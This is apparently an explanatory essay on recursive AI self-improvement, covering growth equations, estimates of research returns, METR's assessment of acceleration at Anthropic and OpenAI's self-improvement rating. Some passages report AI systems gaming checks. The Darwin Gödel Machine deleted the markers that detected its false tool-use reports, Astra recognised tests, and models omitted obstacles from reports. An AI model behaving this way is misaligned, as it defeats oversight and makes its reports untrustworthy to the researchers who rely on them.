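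AlphaEvolve also improved the training of the models it runs on. It made one important calculation 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. This is a feedback loop, but a very weak one. If each round took three months and saved another 1 per cent, the total saving after a year would be about 4 per cent. DeepMind called the gains moderate and said the main restriction is that somebody has to be able to write the scoring program.

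Also in May 2025, researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI described the Darwin Gödel Machine, which came closer to Yudkowsky's picture of a program that rewrites itself. It began as a simple coding agent. In each round an agent read records of its own failures, changed its own code and then attempted a set of programming problems. The system kept weaker versions too, in case one later led to something better. After 80 rounds its score on problems from SWE-bench had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. The score rose less when the researchers made the original agent write all the changes, so the later versions had also become better at making improvements.

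The system found sensible engineering improvements. It gave itself finer tools for viewing and editing files, made several attempts at a problem and picked the best, and kept notes on what had already failed. These were all changes to the harness. The underlying network (a commercial language model), the test problems and the procedure for choosing which agent to modify next stayed the same throughout. The system also repeated Eurisko's trick. When the researchers tried to reward it for no longer falsely reporting that it had used its tools, one version removed the markers they used to detect the false reports.

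In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had an AI agent modify the training code of a small language model. He wrote a page of instructions, kept the data and the test fixed, and limited each training run to five minutes. The agent changed the code, trained the model and kept the change if the model predicted unseen text better. In about two days it tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Applied together to a larger model, they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

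The result is impressive because Karpathy had already tuned this code by hand for a long time. The agent noticed, for example, that he had left out a multiplier in one part of the network. But it corrected and adjusted a design that people had already chosen. Very roughly, it would take about 50 more rounds with gains of this size to match the factor of 352 that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the Transformer, and later rounds would probably find less. Their experiments also suggest that improvements don't simply multiply. The ones they tested would have given a factor of 21.7 if they did, but gave only 7.9 together. The experiments further suggest that a change that helps only at large scale may look useless in a five-minute run, so an agent that keeps whatever helps quickly could discard a change as important as the Transformer.

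Later systems automate more of the process of improving themselves. Hyperagents (2026), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine from a team that included some of the same researchers, can also rewrite the part of itself that proposes changes. It added to itself a lasting memory and ways of tracking its own performance, and some of these improvements helped on new kinds of task. People still supplied the tasks and the scoring. OpenAI's agents now run experiments on a far larger scale, but the company says that people "judge which ideas and results to pursue" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

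### What would count as a counterexample

AI systems can gain abilities that nobody designed, as GPT-3 did with arithmetic and DeepSeek did with self-correction. This is true whether those abilities arrived suddenly or gradually. But every gain so far has come from a process and a score that people built.

The weaker claim is less of an obstacle to an explosion than it sounds, because its effect depends on how often people have to step in. Lenat had to check Eurisko's results as it ran, while Karpathy wrote one page and got 700 experiments. If a single score, such as the cost of training a model to a certain standard, could guide thousands of rounds of improvement, people might have little to do after designing it. But if each score soon stops being useful, because the machine has found a way to cheat or has run out of detectable improvements, progress will keep stalling until people write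 the next one.

A convincing counterexample would therefore be a system that replaces its own measure of success with a better one. Its developers might give it a broad aim, such as making models more useful to scientists, and a benchmark they know to be flawed. The system would have to notice the flaw without a hint, devise a new test and change the training process to do well on it. Outsiders would then compare the resulting model with one trained on the original benchmark, using scientific problems that neither the system nor its developers had seen. Outsiders are necessary because a system that can rewrite its own test can also make it easier, as Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine both show. The developers would need to publish a full record of the run so that others could check that nobody had steered the system towards the new test. They would also need to repeat the experiment several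 times to rule out luck.

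## Does each improvement make the next one easier or harder?

Even if AI systems did all of AI research, including writing and replacing their own tests, progress might still slow down. Each improvement would give a company a larger or better research workforce, but it would also use up one of the easier ideas and leave harder ones. An intelligence explosion would require the workforce to grow fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty. Economists have studied the same two effects in farming, medicine and computer chips, and most recent work on AI uses their equations.

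### The growth equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research produces new technology. Ord writes its central equation as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. Here it stands for algorithmic efficiency, so A doubles when developers need half as much compute for the same result.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- L is the amount of research labour.
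- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. At 0, a fixed staff would raise A by the same percentage every year. Above 0, the percentage shrinks as A rises.

If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff makes progress about 52 per cent faster. If β is 0.4 and the staff stays the same, each doubling of efficiency takes about 32 per cent longer than the one before. To keep a steady pace, the company would have to increase its research staff by 59 per cent with every doubling of efficiency. Jones thought something like this had happened in the whole economy, where a growing population had made up for ideas getting harder to find.

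AI changes the equation because better technology can itself supply the researchers. If a company sets aside a fixed amount of compute, C, for artificial researchers, their number rises in proportion to efficiency. So L = CA, if we leave human researchers out. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

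With compute fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. The growth rate rises with A if λ > β, or equivalently if λ/β > 1.

Chan and colleagues call λ/β the *returns to research effort* and write it as r. Roughly, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1+λ−β. Both are above 1 when λ is greater than β and below 1 when λ is less than β. From here on, r means λ/β.

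### The same chips, two outcomes

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.5. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If we swap the two values, r is 0.67 and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that software improvements alone now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. With that as the length of the first doubling, the total time would be:

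| Doublings | Gain in efficiency | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 5 | 32-fold | 17 months | 30 months |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 26 months | 7.6 years |
| 20 | about a million-fold | 33 months | 38 years |
| All | without limit | 35 months | never |

In the third column, infinitely many doublings take only about 7.7 times as long as the first one, which is singular growth. In the last column, efficiency keeps rising, but the eleventh doubling takes a year and a half. Nobody expects infinitely many doublings, but the two columns already differ enormously in the rows above that one, even though both assume the same chips and starting speed.

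The calculation assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the effective workforce. Cunningham and colleagues treat the loop as a chain of links and multiply their strengths, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. Suppose a doubling of efficiency raised the effective workforce by only 41 per cent, perhaps because the new methods did little to improve research skill. That link would then have a strength of 0.5, and the exponent on A would fall from 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 to 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Progress would fade even though λ/β was still 1.5.

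### Do ideas get harder to find?

In most industries, each improvement makes the next one harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) reported that fields such as computer hardware, farming and drug development needed more and more research to maintain the same rate of progress. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Thorstad, who cites the paper in arguing against the singularity hypothesis, says that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept Moore's law going by spending vastly more on research.

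Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. He adds that a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that artificial researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who is doing the research.

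He is right about that, but it doesn't follow that r is below 1. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort had to rise about 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistors, so r was roughly 5, even though ideas were getting much harder to find. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measured effort in money, which also pays for equipment, so the returns to labour alone would be lower. Chip progress did not become explosive because better chips didn't supply the industry with more chip designers, whereas better AI might supply more AI researchers.

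Thorstad's stronger point is that rapid growth has to last. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known model from 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and demographers now expect a peak of around 11 billion. Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so Thorstad thinks it shows little about later improvements. The table supports his point about how long growth must last. With r at 1.5, progress becomes ten times as fast only after efficiency has risen 100,000-fold, and r would have to stay above 1 throughout. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far off those limits are.

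Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Chess and Go programs have received exponentially more computing power, but their Elo ratings, the standard measure of a player's strength, have risen only linearly. Ord replies that Elo is a logarithmic scale. A player 400 points ahead is about ten to one to win, and a player 800 points ahead is about a hundred to one, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Because neither scale is more correct, there is good reason to work with r, which doesn't require measuring intelligence.

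### Estimates of r for AI

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made the most widely used estimates of r in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), a post for Epoch AI. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if effort doubles every 24 months and efficiency every 16, r is 1.5. Ho and Whitfill took the growth of efficiency from earlier studies of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and used the number of papers published in each field as a proxy for research effort.

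The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 per cent interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the dividing line of 1. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values on both sides of that line. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

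Counting papers is a crude way to measure effort. For instance, a count of language-model papers leaves out computer vision research, but language models use residual connections, which pass information past some of a network's layers and owe a lot to that research. Ho and Whitfill therefore also measured effort using OpenAI's spending and staff from 2022 to 2025. Each year, its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency in the field rose about threefold. With compute weighted at two-thirds and staff at one-third, r is about 0.96. This measure excludes academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise the estimate.

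Chan and colleagues averaged the values from the three fields, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to see how fast progress might accelerate. With these values, each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as it is today. But a λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic. They hope the ratio of λ to β is still about right even if the individual values are not.

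The 17-month figure may be wrong even if the ratio is right, because the ratio determines whether progress accelerates, while the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. If we keep r at 1.39 and set λ to a more believable 0.6, β becomes 0.43. The pace of progress would then take about three years to rise tenfold, and efficiency would have to improve about a million-fold in that time, compared with about 360-fold in Chan and colleagues' calculation.

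The estimates may also be too high because they come from years when companies were rapidly adding compute. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the measured gains may have depended on that growth, as the Transformer's did. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools for agents, and including them would raise r. The estimates also measure the compute needed to *train* a model, while the number of artificial researchers depends on the compute needed to *run* one, and nobody knows whether r is similar for both.

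### Compute for experiments

The equation L = CA counts efficiency gains as extra researchers, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill made a simple correction for this by assuming that compute accounts for a fixed two-thirds of research effort and labour for one-third, so extra labour alone brings only a third of the benefit. This lowers the estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and about 0.6, all well below 1.

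The size of the correction depends on how easily labour can replace compute. A researcher with few chips can think harder about which experiments to run, and if thinking is a good enough substitute for compute, the condition for singular growth is still λ > β. If it is a poor substitute, the supply of chips limits research effort, however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that in this case growth could become explosive only if ideas became easier to find over time. They consider this implausible, because if ideas did become easier to find, human researchers alone would be enough to set off an explosion.

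One study measured how well labour replaces compute, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It estimated the elasticity of substitution from how the companies' mix of compute and staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. An elasticity above 1 means that the two inputs replace each other easily, and one below 1 means that each needs the other.

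The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 2.58 in one model and −0.10 in another. The first model counts raw compute. Calculations became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies shifted heavily towards compute, as one would expect if the two are good substitutes. The second model counts experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies kept paying for them, as one would expect if researchers can't do without them. An elasticity below zero makes no sense in the theory, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

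The data are too weak to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This effectively fixes the number of large experiments each company could run, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate based on experiments badly wrong.

More efficient training would not remove the bottleneck by itself. Each experiment would need less compute, but the company could also train a larger leading model, and realistic tests of ideas for that model would have to be larger too. Learning more from small tests might help. A company whose research compute is a third of its training compute can't run even one full-size experiment, but it can run 333 experiments at a thousandth of the size. Whitfill and Wu assume that researchers' ability to extrapolate from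 small runs stays the same. If artificial researchers got steadily better at extrapolating, the number of useful experiments would rise without any new chips. Some methods show their value only at large scale, though, so small runs can't replace every large one.

A ceiling may also be high enough to allow an explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which labour replaces compute rather poorly but an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would still speed up software progress about 30-fold. A year's progress would then take 12 days, which is an intelligence explosion by the definition used here, although growth to infinity would be impossible. Once research effort had reached its ceiling, progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find. With β at 0.4, the speed-up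 would shrink from 30-fold to tenfold after four more doublings of efficiency.

### Tasks that resist automation

If AI does 90 per cent of the work 100 times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes only about nine times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only ten times as fast. Thorstad expects bottlenecks like this to slow self-improvement.

This limit assumes that the people do nothing else with their time. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, assumes that they can move to the tasks that AI can't do, and that more of one task can partly make up for less of another, with an elasticity of 0.61. When AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and has unlimited compute for them, his formula gives a ceiling of about 370 times what the people could achieve alone. With an elasticity of zero, the ceiling is again a factor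 of ten. The tenth of the work that AI can't do could therefore be a severe bottleneck or a fairly mild one, depending on the elasticity, which economists can only estimate roughly.

The share of AI research that only people can do may also shrink. In Tadepalli's model, AI research is never fully automated, yet progress can still accelerate without end if that share falls fast enough. This requires AI to become both more capable, so that it can take on new tasks, and more efficient to run, so that there are enough copies to do them. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If it only becomes more capable, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and each task gets less computing power.

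Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each requirement, and both must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. He estimates the capability return at 3.45 (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) by combining the growth of METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths. He estimates the efficiency return at 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52). Acceleration sustained itself in 49 per cent of his random draws of the uncertain inputs.

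The 49 per cent figure depends on two simplifications, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model includes only the compute that runs artificial researchers, so shortages of compute for experiments and training can't stop the loop. It also assumes that both trends continue at the same strength however advanced AI becomes. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker trend in 80 per cent of the draws. If he is right, slow gains in the efficiency of running AI are more likely to prevent an explosion than tasks that AI still can't do.

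### Data

Better methods sometimes need more or better data, which an artificial researcher can't always produce by thinking. Ho and Whitfill say that if most software progress turned out to come from better data, they might lower their estimate of the chance of an explosion. This is a real concern because Patel and Han attributed more of the gain in their experiments to data than to model design.

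AI can partly relieve the shortage of training data by creating new practice problems and checking the solutions. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an argument that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same text. If that continues, the fixed supply of human writing will matter less each year. Ord expects the limit to appear instead in skills that depend on knowledge nobody has written down. That would leave a system brilliant at some things and poor at others, but it would slow AI research only if the research relied heavily on such knowledge.

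### Training time and work in sequence

Jones's equation does not limit how much work researchers can do in parallel. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would immediately make progress about 4,000 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, could not produce infinite progress in five minutes. The copies would still have to wait for experiments, some of which must be run one after another.

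Training is the longest wait. If training becomes eight times as efficient, a company can cut a three-month run to about 11 days, but the resulting model will be no more capable than the one the old method would have produced. To get a more capable model, the company has to use some of the efficiency gain for a larger run.

### Why growth to infinity needs shrinking generations

Ord shows that this wait slows growth and also changes which kinds of growth are possible. Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every gain immediately helped to produce the next one, but real feedback happens in steps. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound gets louder about every tenth of a second, because it has to cross the room before being amplified again. In AI research, each turn of the loop may take months. Ord calls this time the *generation time*.

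Capability can't reach infinity at a finite date if generations have a minimum length, however large the improvements become. Suppose every generation takes six months and squares the capability of the one before, starting from 10. Capability goes to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and after three years it is a 1 followed by 64 zeros. It is still finite on every date, because only finitely many generations have been completed by then.

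If each generation takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion, infinitely many fit into a finite time, and capability reaches infinity even if each generation adds a single point. But if the generations take 6 months, then 6/2, 6/3, 6/4 and so on, their length also falls towards zero, yet the total time grows without limit. After five years there have been about 12,000 generations, and capability is still finite.

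Ord proves that growth can be singular only if both the generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite total and the improvements add up to more than any limit. He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero, since most ways of improving AI take some minimum time. A few, such as rewriting the software around a model, take seconds, but he expects them to stop producing gains if the model stays the same.

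So a strong feedback loop normally produces growth that accelerates for a while without approaching infinity. Ord describes how this might happen. AI first shortens the generation time, which raises the growth rate. If each generation is 50 per cent more capable than the last, for example, cutting the generation time from six months to one raises the yearly gain from 2.25-fold to about 130-fold. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth continues at a high but steady rate until AI approaches some limit and levels off.

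This makes singular growth less likely than the continuous equation suggests, but it barely weakens the case for an intelligence explosion, because years of progress could fit into months even if the generation time stayed well above zero. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

His result also limits what anyone can learn from a few months of fast growth. A growth rate that keeps rising by ten percentage points a month never produces a singularity, though its first few months, at 10, 20 and 30 per cent, might look like the start of one. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future course of the loop, so no measurement over a short period can settle it. An estimate of r above 1 is evidence that progress can accelerate from its current level, but weaker evidence about what happens after a thousandfold improvement.

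### Measurements that would pin down r

λ and β are hard to estimate from past data because staff, compute and efficiency all grew at once. An AI company could measure each one by experiment. To find λ, it could set 100 agents and then 1,000 agents to work on the same problem, with the same time and the same chips for experiments. If ten times as many agents made four times as much progress, λ would be about 0.6. To find β, it could give equal teams older and newer training methods to improve. If the newer methods were 16 times as efficient and the team working on them made only a third as much proportional progress, β would be about 0.4. The agents working on the older methods would need to have no knowledge of later discoveries, or the old problems would look far too easy.

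Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different amounts of compute and comparing how much they discover, to see whether labour can replace experiments. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Either result would help more in choosing between Whitfill and Wu's two models than another decade of data from company accounts.

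The companies already hold some of the most useful figures. Chan and colleagues ask them to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimate that today's loop is too weak to sustain itself, and they want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is rising inside the companies. Tadepalli would make measuring that rate the first priority. Published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten, and he calculates that knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty in his model about whether acceleration sustains itself, more than all the other inputs together. Companies would need to report the rate for both training and running models.

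Ord would add the generation time, measured separately for the main training run and for the reinforcement learning that follows. If it fell from one model to the next, outsiders could see how much of a company's acceleration came from shorter generations and how much from larger gains per generation. The companies have to supply most of this data, because testing whether a new method works at the largest scale takes a training run that hardly anyone else can afford.

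## Is AI already speeding up its own improvement?

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying non-public data at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. But the finding is about how fast models improve, which people often confuse with the share of AI research that AI does and with how much that AI work speeds up the research.

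AI could do a large share of AI research without speeding it up much, if people still did the slow parts. Even if research did go faster, models might not improve any faster, because good ideas could be getting harder to find. Models could also improve faster without any help from AI, if a company bought more chips.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic uses its R&D Automation Index to rate the company's research work by how large a part Claude played in it. In September 2026, it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, with people supervising, up from under 1 per cent in February. Naam points out that, on the company's graph, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

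Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made these ratings. Claude may rate its own work too highly, in which case the true share is below 26 per cent. But a bias that stayed the same every month could not have turned a flat trend into a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent, so the increase is probably real unless the way the models rated the work changed.

The index doesn't measure how much faster the research went. Suppose that people used to lead 100 equal pieces of work, and Claude now leads 26 of them without using any human time. If the staff moved to the other 74, they would finish everything about 1.35 times as fast. Suppose instead that people still lead all 100 pieces, and Claude leads another 35 small ones that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude's share is again 26 per cent, but the original work goes no faster. Claude's help with the work that people lead could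 also matter more than all the work it leads.

OpenAI made a similar claim in September, when it announced that, by its own assessment, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The trade publication Help Net Security reported that people had stepped in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A system that needs that much help can still be useful, but OpenAI's claim is about what the system can do and includes no figure for how much faster the company's research now goes.

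### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic has a formal test for whether AI is speeding up its progress. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has set itself for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the two conditions in the July 2026 version:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
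2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In a public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Readers of the public version could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was further from the twofold threshold than it was.

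METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's next estimates were still below two. Mowshowitz traces them in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* through the company's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave an acceleration of at least 1.5, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR then included newer models that Anthropic had not released and got 1.9.

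### What METR found

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Based on the index and other evidence, METR estimates that progress has sped up by a factor of about two, but thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

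METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, on a simple reading AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and Anthropic's pace would be only about 1.2 without it. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

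According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI's help rather than through work AI does alone, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. This matches Christiano's expectation that AI would have a large effect on research before it could replace researchers.

Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. This makes it less likely that the evaluators' expectations biased their result.

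### How solid the doubling is

The figure of 1.9 depends a lot on how it is calculated. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

The drop to 1.4 matters because Anthropic may partly have been catching up. A company that is behind can improve faster than the leader by adopting methods others have already found, but its pace will slow once it draws level. Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's index, but in November its new model, Fable 5.2, was about level with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz sees at least some chance that catching up explains the change in Anthropic's trend.

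A single jump could also look like a faster trend. Suppose a company's models normally gain 15 points a year on some index. If one unusually good model adds an extra 13 points and the old pace then resumes, the company gains 28 points that year and 15 the next. Mowshowitz accepts that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos, but argues that the unreleased ones rule this out because they continue the steeper line. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on a few recent models that outsiders can't test.

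METR gives two reasons why it may have overstated the acceleration. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, where AI improves fastest, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

Readers also can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster too, increasing the risks that METR worries about, but he accepted that the cuts make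 METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic's progress has probably accelerated, partly because of AI. It is much less certain that the acceleration is twofold or that it will last. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report, thinks the company has already crossed it.

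### How much faster the researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace at which models improve, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates the researchers' speedup from that doubling in three steps.

Models improve because developers find better methods and use more training compute. Compute has been growing no faster than before, so all of the acceleration has to come from better methods. If methods and compute used to contribute one unit of progress each, methods now have to contribute three for the overall rate of progress to double, because compute still contributes one. If methods used to contribute twice as much as compute, their contribution has to rise 2.5-fold. Cotra allows for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI caused and uses a range of 2 to 3.

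Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In the simplest formula economists use, if the two matter equally and experimental compute follows its previous trend, the speed of progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour therefore has to become four to nine times as productive to make progress two to three times as fast.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The company has to keep raising its researchers' productivity to maintain the new pace, so after several months of acceleration, the productivity figure must be higher than the one that started the acceleration. Cotra's final estimate is about 10, which she calls very uncertain.

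The second step contributes most of this uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill gave labour a weight of one-third instead of one-half when they adjusted their estimates of r. With that weight, labour would have to become eight to 27 times as productive even before the third step. The required increase would be smaller if AI also helped researchers choose better experiments, because they would then get more out of the same chips.

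Cotra's estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff say about themselves. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff using the most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains don't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report. It objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarse questions, and noted that its own research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

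The agreement between the two figures therefore adds little evidence. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic measured the speed-up directly, for example by randomly assigning similar research tasks to staff with and without the newest model.

### The wider trend

Released models show no clear sign of a doubling in 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with about 8 before. A later calculation gives 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the leading score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. That is slightly above the trend, but the difference is too small to mean much.

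AI research assistants are very unlikely to have caused the change of pace in 2024, because AI still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code in January 2025. Since the pace of AI progress can almost double for other reasons, the present speed-up doesn't by itself show that a feedback loop has started.

A steady yearly gain in points still amounts to very fast improvement. Naam quotes Epoch's rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. The length of task a model can complete would therefore grow eightfold a year at 15 points a year, and 64-fold at 30.

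The industry's steady trend and Anthropic's doubling are compatible. Anthropic may have caught up with the leaders without pushing the best released score above its trend line. Its strongest models may also be missing from Epoch's data because it hasn't released them, in which case the index will rise faster once such models come out. If the index is still rising by about 15 points a year at the end of 2027, the doubling was probably temporary or confined to Anthropic.

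### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers two new models, Astra and the smaller Sol. It rates Astra "High" for AI self-improvement and Sol below that level. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at the "High" level, though an unreleased model may have reached it earlier.

High is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its system for rating dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, Critical, requires either a superhuman research agent or sustained progress fast enough to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Because High depends on how much help researchers get, a company could reach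 it long before its models improved twice as fast.

Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the five tests behind the rating. Two of them, debugging failed experiments and speeding up the training of a small language model, are tests that OpenAI had already used for GPT-6 Astra. The others are:

- writing a small program that does a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip;
- improving an already trained model at a given task, with limited time and compute;
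- building a machine learning model from competition data and predicting examples it has not seen.

Mowshowitz called Astra's score on the training-speed test a huge jump. He thinks the tests give an incomplete picture but are good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model.

All five tests give the model a problem that someone else has chosen and check the result. The agents Kirgis and colleagues studied could already do most work of this kind, but they failed at judging whether an idea was worth pursuing, which none of these tests measures. The scores also don't show how often people at OpenAI have to step in, or whether the company's models are improving faster. On OpenAI's own version of Epoch's index, Astra was only slightly ahead of Sol, although the two models got different ratings for self-improvement.

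Some of OpenAI's other findings make the scores harder to trust. Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when someone was testing it, and both new models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI also warns that a research model could alter the code or results of an evaluation, or mislead researchers about an experiment. If companies use AI to measure how much AI helps them, such behaviour could distort the measurements.

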